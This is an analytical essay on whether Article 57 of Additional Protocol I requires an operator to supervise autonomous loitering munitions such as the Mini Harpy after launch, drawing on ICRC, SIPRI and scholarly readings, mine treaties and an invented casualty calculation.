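# Human supervision of autonomous attacks as a feasible precaution under Article 57

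## The duty to take precautions and the supervision of autonomous weapons

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions an attacker must take to spare civilians. It is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Governments and lawyers now have to work out what the article requires of someone who launches an autonomous weapon, which selects and strikes targets without a person choosing each one. One question is whether the attacker must keep an operator who watches the weapon after launch and can stop it.

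Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Mini Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives onto it. It can home in on enemy radar emissions, and its camera sends video to an operator. When IAI (2019) unveiled the weapon, it promised operators control "up to the last moment", including the power to call off an attack at any stage. A later brochure, IAI's *Mini Harpy* (2025), presents the "man in the loop" as a way to avoid collateral damage. But IAI's product page also lists "Fully Autonomous" operation as an option. An attacker can therefore send the same munition after the same radars with or without an operator.

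Suppose one of those radars is mounted on a truck parked beside a block of flats. The radar emits the same signal there as in an empty field, so a munition that responds only to the signal will attack in either place. An operator who sees the flats on the video can stop the attack. The operator would be much less useful over open desert, where few civilians are at risk.

Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions against incidental harm to civilians. One such precaution is to have an operator watch the weapon with the means to stop it. Article 57 may therefore require an operator where this supervision is practicable and would reduce the expected civilian harm. This conditional argument applies to each attack separately, and it does not support a duty to supervise if either condition fails. It is much narrower than the general requirement of human judgment, the claim that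 IHL demands a human decision in every attack.

If the argument is right, an attacker who has a working video link but leaves the operator out needs a legally recognised justification. Otherwise, the attacker may decide on tactical grounds whether to involve the operator, so long as the attack satisfies the other rules. States have not settled the point. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that a number of states read the duty of precaution as requiring real-time human involvement, while others, including Germany, hold that it does not necessarily require it.

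### Autonomous weapons, activation and target profiles

Governments have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, defines an AWS as a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Bruun and colleagues use nearly the same wording.

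Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human act to select and strike a target. It need not coincide with launch. For example, if an operator steers a munition to its search area and then switches it to autonomous mode, activation occurs at the switch.

From then on, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile. The profile describes a type of target by features that sensors can measure, such as shape, infrared or radar signature, speed and direction of travel. It covers a class of objects, for example radars of a certain type, and does not specify which one the weapon will hit.

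A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a person or vehicle sets them off without further action by the soldier who laid them. A drone that navigates by itself but fires only at a target a person has chosen falls outside the definition.

The ICRC's earlier technical study, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), uses anti-radar loitering weapons to distinguish a weapon's reliability from its user's knowledge of what it will attack. Such a weapon may always detect the right type of radar signal and attack nothing else, but the person who activates it still does not know which radar it will attack, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby. Better engineering of the radar seeker would not reduce this uncertainty. Supervision is one way to reduce it, because the operator can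 learn things after activation that nobody could know beforehand.

### Approving a strike, watching it, or having no say

People can stand in three different relations to a weapon that searches for its own targets.

In the most restrictive arrangement, the machine searches for targets and proposes strikes, but a human must approve each strike before it fires. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon that works this way is not an AWS. A SIPRI survey that the ICRC cites in its 2019 study found 49 existing systems that met its definition of an AWS, and 50 that recognise targets automatically but leave the decision to attack to an operator.

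With a human "on the loop", by contrast, the weapon strikes unless the operator stops it, so an operator who is distracted or no longer understands the situation in effect lets the attack go ahead. Below, "supervision" refers to this arrangement, which the conditional argument would preserve.

With some autonomous weapons, nobody can intervene after activation. Examples are a contact mine and a munition that has flown beyond the range of its radio link and cannot be recalled. The attacker can take precautions only beforehand, in choosing the target profile, area and duration.

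Manufacturers' labels do not correspond exactly to these arrangements. In its brochure *HAROP* (2025), IAI describes a larger munition as "supervised by remote human-in-the-loop mission control" and adds that the operator can abort. That wording could mean that the operator must approve the strike or can only prevent it. IAI calls the older Harpy "Fully Autonomous", which does not by itself show whether anyone can call the weapon back. A lawyer applying Article 57 has to ask what the weapon does if the operator does nothing or tries to stop it.

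The conditional argument would also favour human approval of each strike over supervision if approval were just as practicable in a given attack and would spare more civilians.

### What an operator needs in order to supervise

Putting someone in front of a screen is not enough. In its 2019 study the ICRC names three things that effective supervision requires.

The operator must have continuous situational awareness, covering both the state of the weapon and the surroundings of the target. This includes some knowledge of what the weapon will do next, which the operator needs to judge when to step in. For the radar beside the flats, the video must be sharp enough, and the camera must point the right way, to show the flats before the dive is nearly over.

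The operator must also have enough time to intervene. IAI lists the Mini Harpy's speed as 200 knots, or roughly 100 metres a second. If the munition holds that speed and is a kilometre away when the operator first notices the building, about ten seconds remain to recognise the problem, decide and send the command. At five kilometres, the operator would have about 50 seconds.

Finally, the operator needs a way to intervene. A distant weapon requires a permanent communication link, while a nearby one may have a physical control. Jamming the link can simultaneously cut off the video the operator uses to monitor the weapon and the command to stop it.

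Intervention here means any act that cancels, suspends or redirects an attack after activation. Deactivation is an intervention that switches off the autonomous function. How much the attacker loses by intervening depends on the weapon. IAI advertises "abort and re-attack" for the Mini Harpy, so an operator who breaks off an attack loses some of the munition's flying time, listed as one hour in the 2025 brochure, and perhaps the chance to hit that radar, but can use the same munition to try again. A precaution is harder to dismiss as impracticable when the attacker loses little by taking it.

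The ICRC regards supervision with the ability to intervene and deactivate as an "absolute minimum" against the unpredictability of autonomous weapons, but not as a full solution. An operator who can supervise, intervene and deactivate may still trust the machine too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

### The outline of Article 57

Article 57 lists separate duties. Quéguiner (2006) quotes its first three paragraphs in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. The table summarizes those paragraphs and gives the number of each parallel rule in the ICRC's study of customary law.

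| Paragraph | What the attacker must do | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care, in all military operations, to spare civilians and civilian objects | 15 |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the law allows an attack on it | 16 |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm | 17 |
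| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military advantage anticipated | 18 |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive | 19 |
| 57(2)(c) | Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | 20 |
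| 57(3) | Where several targets offer a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least | 21 |

The duty of constant care applies to "military operations" and is broader than the duties in the second paragraph, which apply only to attacks, meaning acts of violence against the enemy. Quéguiner takes "military operations" to include troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting. He also argues that constant care creates obligations of its own and is not a mere preamble. A fourth paragraph, which the table omits, requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air.

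In Article 57, "feasible" qualifies the duties to verify targets and to choose weapons and tactics with care, but not the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The ICRC's version of the customary rule, however, requires the attacker to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend. How far each clause supports a duty to supervise depends on its wording.

### What "feasible" means

Additional Protocol I does not define "feasible". The usual definition comes from the protocols on mines and incendiary weapons to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons and had 128 parties in the United Nations treaty record. These protocols define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", given all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military. The ICRC applies the same definition to Article 57.

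Under this wording, whether supervision was feasible depends on the circumstances "at the time", meaning what the attacker could do then, given its resources and what it could reasonably know. The definition also includes both humanitarian and military considerations, so neither the inconvenience of supervision nor the lives it would have saved is enough on its own to settle whether it was feasible.

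The 1996 version of the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the use of Mines* is more specific. It lists some of the circumstances relevant to whether a precaution is feasible, including the availability of alternatives and possible measures to protect civilians, such as "monitoring". The list concerns mines and similar devices, so it does not govern a loitering munition. It is still suggestive, because mines are the autonomous weapon that states have regulated longest, and the drafters saw monitoring them as a measure to consider.

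Bruun and colleagues list factors that affect which precautions are feasible in attacks generally, namely the military advantage sought, the risk to the attacker's own forces, the nature of the target, the technical characteristics of the weapon and the availability of other means. The attacker's resources also matter. Quéguiner argues that the duty to verify a target does not require attackers to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but does require them to use the most effective means reasonably available. If the same holds for supervision, a force does not breach Article 57 merely by lacking a video link, but it is in a weaker position if it has one and leaves it off.

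### Who is bound

IHL places duties on people and the parties they fight for, not on weapons. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets, choose means with care and refrain from excessive attacks, but its clause on cancelling or suspending an attack does not specify who must act. In modern forces, one person rarely does all the planning and deciding. Bruun and colleagues found broad agreement that the duty may rest on several people at once, and they report the United States' position that a commander with authority over the resources a precaution needs might decide whether it is feasible. For supervision, this could be whoever assigns the operators and radio channels rather than the soldier who launches the munition.

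As a treaty, Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and it deals with international armed conflicts. It had 175 parties as of June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom are parties, but several important military powers are not. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. The Mini Harpy comes from Israel, and IAI first exhibited it in Bangalore, India.

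Those states are still subject to customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005), a chapter of the ICRC's study of that law, concludes that Rule 15 is customary in both international and non-international conflicts, including civil wars. The chapter traces the idea to a 1907 Hague convention, which required a naval commander who had to bombard an undefended town at once to keep the harm to the town as small as possible. It also notes that no state has entered a reservation to Article 57(1).

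The study is evidence of customary law and not a treaty, so a state can dispute how it words a rule. This matters here because Article 57 attaches the phrase "all feasible precautions" to the choice of means and methods of attack, while Rule 15 requires all feasible precautions of any kind to avoid or minimise incidental civilian harm. A duty to keep watching a weapon after activation fits easily under Rule 15, but under Article 57 it has to fall under one of the separate clauses.

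## What the text of Article 57 supports

Article 57 does not mention supervision, so a duty to supervise has to follow from one of its general clauses. The two main candidates are Article 57(2)(a)(ii), the choice clause, which governs the choice of "means and methods of attack", and Article 57(2)(b), the cancellation clause, which requires attackers to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The choice clause gives the better argument, because the wording of the cancellation clause requires operators to act on what they see but does not clearly require anyone to monitor the attack.

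### Supervision as a method of attack

The choice clause requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing means (weapons) and methods (ways of using them). Sending a Mini Harpy with an operator supervising it and sending it without one are two methods of using the same weapon. If supervision is feasible and would be expected to reduce harm to civilians, an attacker who sends the weapon unsupervised has omitted a feasible precaution.

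Quéguiner reads "method of attack" broadly. He rejects a commentary that reduced the clause to a duty to bomb accurately in populated areas, because neither the text nor the drafting history supports that reading. His examples of other choices that the clause covers include the timing, place and direction of an attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, pilots were advised to approach urban bridges from a direction in which bombs released too early or too late would fall into the river and not onto housing. If the direction of a bombing run is part of the method, the presence of an operator seems to be part of it too.

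Article 57 less clearly requires an attacker to choose the less harmful method. Lawyers have already debated this question for precision-guided bombs. Quéguiner quotes Danielle Infeld, who wrote after the Gulf War that no rule requires the most discriminating weapon. Quéguiner also quotes a 1994 Australian military manual that left the choice to the commander even where an unguided bomb might cause collateral damage. By the same reasoning, an attacker could do without an operator's supervision whenever the expected civilian harm was not excessive.

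Quéguiner replies that proportionality is not the only test. If it were, the choice clause would add nothing to the ban on excessive harm, which follows it in the same paragraph. He concludes that states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons, but must use any they have when doing so is practically possible. He concedes that most legal writing took the opposite view when he published in 2006. The argument for supervision depends on his reading being correct.

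The case for supervision is in one respect easier than the case for precision bombs, because each bomb can be used only once, while switching on a video link already built into a munition uses few resources. But operators and radio channels can run short, so a force launching forty munitions at once faces much the same rationing problem as one with few precision bombs.

The clause has two further limits. It applies to the people who plan or decide on an attack, including the commander who chooses whether to staff the console, but it sets no duties for the operator once the munition is in the air. It also concerns "incidental" harm, which most naturally means harm to civilians in an attack on a military target. Quéguiner counts victims of mistaken identification as collateral casualties, but another clause deals with those mistakes directly.

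### Verifying the particular target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military. Before activating an autonomous weapon, the user can verify that the target profile describes a military radar and that such radars are probably in the search area. Nobody can yet verify the particular radar, because nobody knows which one the munition will find. If "the objectives to be attacked" means the actual objects and not only their type, an operator watching the approach may be the only person able to complete the verification.

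The signal may be enough to show that the radar parked beside the flats is a military target, but the attacker still does not know about the flats. Quéguiner reads the verification duty as covering the target's immediate surroundings too, because an attacker who knows nothing about them cannot judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

The difficulty is timing, because the clause binds people who plan or decide, and they normally do their checking beforehand. Quéguiner cites the scholar Jorge Urbina's view that the attacker must update the information if time passes between the decision and the attack, in case the target has changed. An hour of loitering looks like such a gap if the attack takes place when the munition dives. If the attack begins at activation, there is no gap, and the duty to update ends as the munition starts searching.

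A supervisor who could stop the dive but lets it continue might also count as someone who "decides upon" the attack. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, finds some support for a broad reading in the negotiating record of Additional Protocol I. Switzerland complained that the phrase could burden junior personnel with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and several other delegations agreed. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Jensen quotes, a very large majority nevertheless wanted one provision to cover all situations, including close combat in which junior officers have to decide. An operator with an abort button is in a comparable position. But the record concerns officers who order attacks, and a broad reading would have to extend it to someone who merely fails to stop one.

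Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, so a machine may do so if it can perform the analysis well enough. This is an objection to the general requirement of human judgment, but it is compatible with the conditional argument. If a weapon checks its targets so well that an operator would catch nothing more, supervision no longer reduces civilian harm and is not required under that argument.

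### "If it becomes apparent"

On a first reading, the cancellation clause seems to require supervision. An attacker can call off an attack only if they can learn that it has become unlawful and can then stop the weapon, so they must keep both abilities.

The last step does not follow from the words alone. The duty to cancel applies only if the problem "becomes apparent", and a conditional duty does not normally include a duty to find out whether its condition holds. For example, a rule that people must hand in any wallet they find does not require them to look for wallets. The clause also does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent.

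Britain interpreted the duty to cancel or suspend an attack narrowly when it ratified the protocol. Its declaration, reproduced in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, limits the duty to people with the "authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". Someone who has launched a munition that has no radio link cannot do either, so on this view they do not breach the duty when the munition attacks the wrong target.

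Most of Quéguiner's illustrations fit this reading, because they involve people who were already observing the target area. In one, an aircrew finds a protective emblem on a building that its orders describe as a command centre. In another, a tank driver sees a crowd of fleeing civilians shelter under the bridge he is about to shell. In the third, from a NATO briefing in April 1999, a pilot attacking a radar noticed after launch that it stood near a church, and steered the laser-guided weapon away to explode in the woods. This case shows that the duty can continue after launch, but not that the pilot would have had to watch if the weapon had not needed guidance.

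In an incident from the same month, the attackers went further and sought out new information. NATO aircraft had repeatedly attacked a presumed military convoy in Yugoslavia when planners began to doubt that it was one, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. The planners suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. It reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, and NATO cancelled the attacks. But the planners sought this information because they already had doubts, and a duty to investigate doubts is weaker than a duty to keep watching in case some arise. Quéguiner thinks the planners acted properly once they had doubts but may still be liable for not having had them before the first strikes.

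The best argument for a wider reading is that the narrow one would let an attacker escape the duty by removing the camera or leaving out the radio. The British wording has the same weakness, since the attacker often controls whether there is a "practical possibility" of stopping the weapon. Lawyers interpret treaties in light of their purpose, and the purpose here is to stop attacks that should not go ahead. The ICRC holds that attackers must gather information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It treats the duty to cancel as evidence that instructions given in advance are not enough.

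The customary version of the clause helps only a little, because "everything feasible" applies to cancelling an attack, not to finding out whether there is reason to cancel it. It therefore supports requiring a working abort command more than requiring a video feed.

Quéguiner's remark that the tank driver may not carry on in "wilful blindness" suggests a middle position. An attacker who switches off a working video feed so that nobody will see what the munition is diving at comes close to wilful blindness, unlike one whose munition never had a camera. The cancellation clause can reasonably prohibit switching off the feed without creating a general duty to watch. That duty has to come from the clauses on choosing methods and verifying targets. Once somebody is watching, the cancellation clause governs what they must do.

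The cancellation clause also covers less harm than the choice clause. If the operator sees two civilian night watchmen beside a valuable radar, and their expected deaths would not be excessive, the cancellation clause does not require an abort. The choice clause requires the attacker to minimise even harm that is not excessive, so it may require a method that lets the operator wait ten minutes for the watchmen to leave, provided the delay causes little military disadvantage.

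The cancellation clause does not specify a human either. Jensen accepts that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, but he would allow it to act on evidence from its own sensors or from outside. A seeker that recognises a crowd and breaks off the dive might therefore satisfy him. Under the choice clause, one would still have to ask how many wrongful strikes an operator would prevent that the seeker would not.

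### Shells and missiles that nobody can recall

Jensen concludes that the duty to cancel an attack applies until launch and that some attacks cannot be stopped afterwards. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace this problem to the first human who "hurled a rock in anger". An artillery crew cannot stop a shell in the air, and many fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves to their targets, accept no commands after launch.

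Weapons that cannot be recalled once fired, such as ordinary artillery shells, are lawful in principle, so Article 57 does not always require the power to stop an attack. This does not refute the argument that the article requires that power where it is feasible, because recalling an ordinary shell is not feasible. An artillery commander must still verify the target beforehand and choose the timing and ammunition with care.

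The attacker's knowledge also differs. A gunner fires at a place that somebody has selected, and the shell usually lands within a minute or two. A soldier who locks a missile onto a tank has picked that tank, so the missile is not an autonomous weapon. In both cases the attacker has information about the thing the weapon will hit, and that information has little time to go out of date. The user of a loitering munition has information about a type of target and an area, and may wait an hour for the strike, so an operator who supervises the attack can add much more to what was known at launch.

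However, the difference is one of degree. A subsonic cruise missile sent to fixed coordinates a thousand kilometres away flies for more than an hour, during which a bus may stop beside the target. If the missile has a camera and a two-way link, the conditional argument applies to it as well, because the choice clause applies whether or not a weapon selects its own targets. Anyone who applies the argument to autonomous weapons must also apply it to such missiles. This may make the argument less attractive to armed forces, but it is consistent with Quéguiner's view that a force must use a weapon that allows more care if it already has one.

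A harder version of the objection is that, if supervision reduces harm, an attacker must always replace a shell with a munition that can be stopped. As with precision bombs, Article 57 requires this only where the alternative is available and practicable and would spare civilians. Such a munition may carry a larger warhead, arrive too late or be needed elsewhere, so the shell will remain a lawful choice in many attacks.

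### When an autonomous attack begins and ends

Additional Protocol I defines attacks to include both offensive and defensive violence, but it does not specify when an attack starts or ends. The omission hardly matters for a rifle shot, but an autonomous weapon may search for a long time between the last human act and the strike. According to a source Jensen cites, one version of the Harpy can fly for up to nine hours.

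In a 2021 study for SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac discuss two ways to determine when an attack begins. The first is based on when a person or object comes into direct danger. That could be when the weapon selects something to hit, when it first identifies a possible target, or as early as activation, when everyone in the search area is potentially at risk. The second is based on the human act that sets the attack off. The 1996 mines protocol to the CCW supports the second approach. It prohibits the "indiscriminate use" of mines and defines such use by reference to their "placement", so the relevant act is laying the mine, even though it may not explode for weeks. For an autonomous weapon, the nearest equivalent is activation. Boulanin and colleagues allow a possible exception for a weapon that is activated far from its target area and starts searching only when it arrives.

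The ICRC also says an attack begins when a human activates the weapon, and it counts each instance in which the weapon selects and strikes something as an attack. Its main reason is that humans must make the legal assessments and, with these weapons, can make them only before activation. The United States has been more cautious. In a 2019 paper for the CCW group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, it wrote that firing a weapon might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating one might not be an attack.

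If the ICRC is right, the attacker must complete the planning duties before activation and for every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its search. Supervision does not replace this assessment, so a commander cannot send a munition over a crowded city with no idea what it will hit and leave the operator to decide which strikes to stop. The commander can take planned supervision into account when estimating civilian harm, but only to the extent that the operator and the communications link are likely to be effective.

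The whole search also becomes part of the attack, so the cancellation clause applies throughout. This matters less than it seems to, because a planned attack can be cancelled before it begins, and Quéguiner notes that attackers usually cancel before the first bombs fall. The clause therefore covers recalling a loitering munition that has not yet found a target, whether the recall suspends an attack in progress or cancels a future one.

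The starting point matters more for the planning duties. If the attack began only when the munition selected a radar, the duties to verify the target and refrain from excessive attacks would apply at a moment when no human decides anything. A lawyer could say that the machine performs these duties, which many states reject, or that a human must intervene before each strike, which is the general requirement of human judgment. Activation is the more workable starting point for anyone who wants to apply Article 57 without accepting either conclusion, because it lets them rely on the human decision made then, as the ICRC's starting point does.

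The text of Article 57 leaves a gap after launch. An attacker might lawfully launch without supervision because jamming makes it impossible at activation, then regain the video feed twenty minutes later when the jamming stops. The attacker chose the method on the facts at launch, and the cancellation clause arguably applies only once somebody sees a problem. Boulanin and colleagues point out that those who rely on feasibility have not settled whether "at the time" means activation or the weapon's arrival in the target area.

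Article 57(1) is the best available clause for this gap. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, and a munition's flight is part of a military operation whether or not the attack has begun. According to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, the duty applies throughout planning and execution, and the care it demands generally rises with the risk to civilians. Jensen quotes a stricter reading from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding restatement of the law on cyber operations by a group of experts that included Jensen. Under that reading, constant care in cyber operations requires "situational awareness at all times", not only during preparation.

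Some states and experts infer from the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) that someone must supervise an autonomous weapon directly and be able to intervene. For this view, Boulanin and colleagues cite a paper that Venezuela submitted for the Non-Aligned Movement and a joint commentary by another group of states. Opponents reply that precautions depend on what is feasible. Article 57(1) does not contain the word "feasible", but a duty of care cannot sensibly require the impossible. The duty also does not prescribe a particular measure, and an attacker may also show care by keeping the search short or the area small. But it is difficult to describe leaving the screen off as constant care when the video returns and an operator is free to watch it.

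Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack ends when nobody is in direct danger any longer. The operator may have deactivated the weapon, or the weapon may have destroyed itself, used up its payload or stopped searching. An operator's intervention can make it unclear whether an attack has ended. An operator who breaks off a dive and sends the munition at the same radar ten minutes later has probably suspended and resumed the same attack, but one who loads a new target profile may have started another. A new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, which the operator who redirects the munition may have to make.

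### What the law on mines shows

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 prohibits drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also requires anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings. Both rules require a mine to become harmless after its user loses control of where it is.

The convention is less strict about anchored mines that stay in place. Article 3 requires "every possible precaution" for the safety of peaceful shipping, and the parties undertake to do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time. If the mines cease to be under surveillance, the party that laid them must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. So the drafters considered mines that nobody was watching and required a warning, but did not require the navy to keep a ship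 there.

The 1996 mines protocol contains a more explicit rule on monitoring. A party may hand-lay anti-personnel mines that lack self-destruction and self-deactivation features only inside a marked area that is monitored by military personnel and fenced or otherwise blocked off to keep civilians out. It must normally clear the mines before it abandons the area. Of the anti-personnel mines it lays outside such an area, at least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must meet these limits even inside a monitored area. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible".

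Quéguiner would see these provisions as support for a general duty, because he holds that treaties on particular weapons merely apply obligations already in Additional Protocol I. His view cannot fully explain the provisions. Hague Convention VIII is 70 years older than Article 57, and no one could derive a 30-day limit or a 10 percent failure rate from the words "all feasible precautions". If Article 57 had already required armies to monitor their minefields, much of the negotiation over monitoring would have been unnecessary.

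The more plausible reading is that the general duty existed but did not specify which measures it required. States disagreed about what was practicable, so they wrote specific rules. These rules favour supervision in some circumstances but do not require it in all. For mines laid by hand, an army can watch the area or use mines that expire. An autonomous munition that destroys itself after an hour resembles such a mine, and a lawyer could cite the protocol to defend launching it unsupervised.

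The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is further evidence against an unconditional duty to supervise. It bans most cluster munitions but exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The exempted weapons include sensor-fused munitions, which the ICRC classes as autonomous weapons. Typical designs search for only a short time after release, and no operator can stop them. The exemption would be strange if the states that agreed to it had believed that an autonomous weapon always needed a supervisor, though they did not decide that every use of these munitions satisfies Article 57.

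Mine law also shows the limits of precautions. Most states eventually decided that fences, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms did not make anti-personnel mines acceptable, and in 1997 they agreed to ban them. That history is a reason to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it is not evidence that Article 57 already contains the rules such a treaty would supply.

### An invented example

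The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker plans to send a loitering munition after an enemy radar. Without supervision, there is a 4 percent chance of a wrongful strike, meaning one the attacker would have had to call off if someone had seen what was there. Each wrongful strike causes three civilian casualties, so the expected harm is 0.04 × 3 = 0.12 civilian casualties per attack.

A supervisor who catches 60 percent of the wrongful strikes reduces the expected harm to 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048. If jamming leaves the link working only 30 percent of the time, and the munition continues unsupervised when the link fails, the supervisor catches 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent of the wrongful strikes, and the expected harm is 0.82 × 0.12, or about 0.098. Supervision then prevents about a fifth of the harm, compared with three fifths when the link always works.

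Supervision also has disadvantages for the attacker. The operator's transmissions may reveal the control station and expose its crew to attack. The radar may switch off or drive away while the operator hesitates. The operator may also misread the video and abort a lawful strike. Suppose that the operator mistakenly aborts 5 percent of proper strikes when the link works, and that the other disadvantages are ignored. Out of 100 attacks, 96 would be proper strikes if nobody intervened. The table also includes a munition that breaks off automatically when it loses its link.

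| Arrangement | Expected civilian casualties in 100 attacks | Proper strikes lost |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 12 | 0 |
| Supervisor, link always works | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Link works 30% of the time, munition continues alone without it | 9.8 | 1.4 |
| Link works 30% of the time, munition breaks off without it | 1.4 | 68.6 |

The calculation assumes that jamming is no more common near civilians than elsewhere, which may be false if the enemy places both radars and jammers in towns. Even so, it shows that the outcome depends heavily on what the munition does when the link fails. Breaking off the attack spares the most civilians, but the attacker loses more than two thirds of the targets.

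The attack would probably satisfy the proportionality rule even without a supervisor, because most commanders would judge an expected 0.12 casualties acceptable for destroying an air-defence radar. The duty to minimise harm still applies, and Article 57 sets no minimum size for the expected reduction in harm.

The law does not specify how many radars a civilian life is worth, or how much danger an operator must accept to save a civilian. The accepted meaning of "feasible" includes both humanitarian and military considerations but assigns no weights to them. With a perfect link, the attacker spares 7.2 civilians and loses 4.8 proper strikes. If the link works, the crew is safe and another munition can return for any radar that escapes, an attacker has little excuse for leaving the operator out. Under jamming, an operator must transmit through 100 attacks, at some risk to the crew, to spare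 about two people. Two conscientious commanders could disagree about whether Article 57 requires this without either misreading it.

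## The reasoning of the Red Cross and campaign groups

The ICRC bases its argument on Article 57 in part VI(C) of its October 2025 position paper, which it reissued in a version dated December 2025. Campaign groups want similar controls on autonomous weapons but rely mostly on ethical arguments and a proposed treaty. This difference matters because only an argument from existing law can show that an attacker who leaves out the human operator today is breaking the law.

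### Judging feasibility across the available weapons

The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot by itself justify omitting a precaution that would have reduced the risk to civilians. In its view, the attacker must also consider precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon or method. It therefore rejects the defence that an attacker who launched a weapon nobody could stop complied with Article 57 because stopping it was not feasible.

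A force might have two munitions that can reach the radar beside the flats, one with a camera and a video link and the other with only a radar seeker. If it launches the second, nobody can call off the dive, but the ICRC would ask why it did not launch the first. On this reasoning, feasibility depends on what the attacker had available as well as on the munition in flight. An attacker therefore gains no legal advantage by choosing the weapon without the video link, as it might under the cancellation clause alone.

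This principle applies Quéguiner's view of precision bombs to control after launch. Part VI(C) presents it as the ICRC's view and does not address the older dispute about whether a commander must use the less harmful weapon.

The ICRC applies the principle to weapons that select and strike targets too fast for a human to intervene. If another weapon would have let someone intervene before the strike and so minimise civilian harm, the rules on precautions "may require" the attacker to use it. The ICRC treats warnings in the same way, since an autonomous weapon may make it impossible to warn the people an attack may affect. The alternative could be a remotely controlled drone whose operator approves every shot, which is more human control than supervision provides. The argument may not require any human control when a ship is under missile attack, because the ship may have no slower weapon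 that would save it.

The ICRC applies the same reasoning to a choice between two autonomous weapons. It says the attacker may, in some circumstances, have to choose the one that allows rapid intervention and deactivation.

The ICRC concludes that including safety features such as self-deactivation mechanisms and sensor-based fuses does not "in and of itself" fulfil the requirement to take all feasible precautions. Under that wording, these features can still help to meet the requirement, since they may leave less harm for an operator to prevent.

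### "May require" and "need to be designed"

The ICRC uses cautious wording about the choice of weapon. Its phrase "may require" fits the conditional argument, since neither gives a single answer for all attacks.

The ICRC's wording on design is firmer. The ICRC says, without using "may" or "feasible", that autonomous weapons "need to be designed" so that the user can monitor and assess the circumstances and, where appropriate, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. The reissue left both wordings unchanged from the ICRC's October text.

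The ICRC's stated reason for human supervision is that the user must be able to cancel or suspend an attack when the law requires it, and it cites the customary rule on cancellation. This assumes that a duty to stop an unlawful attack implies a duty to keep the means of noticing one, which is disputed. It is also hard to say who owes the second duty, because a weapons designer neither plans nor decides upon attacks, and a commander cannot add a video link to a munition the night before an attack.

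The legal review of new weapons is a more promising way to influence their design. Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC argues that a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits the ICRC recommends, depending on how the state expects to use the weapon. But a review need not always require human supervision. Instead of requiring a radio link, the reviewer could approve a munition that operators cannot stop after launch for use against warships far from shipping lanes, and forbid its use near a coast.

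The phrase "need to be designed" is therefore most persuasive as practical advice, because a force that wants to use autonomous weapons lawfully in varied conditions will need many of them to have these controls. If it is read as a separate duty covering every autonomous weapon, it goes further than the rules the ICRC cites for it.

### Self-destruction as a fallback

As an alternative to its design requirement, the ICRC says that weapons the user cannot supervise and deactivate must have an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with self-deactivation as a backup. They must stop functioning as autonomous weapons once they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were launched. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) includes the same alternative and attributes the wording to the 1996 mines protocol.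 It takes its definition of self-deactivation from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which defines it as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component such as a battery.

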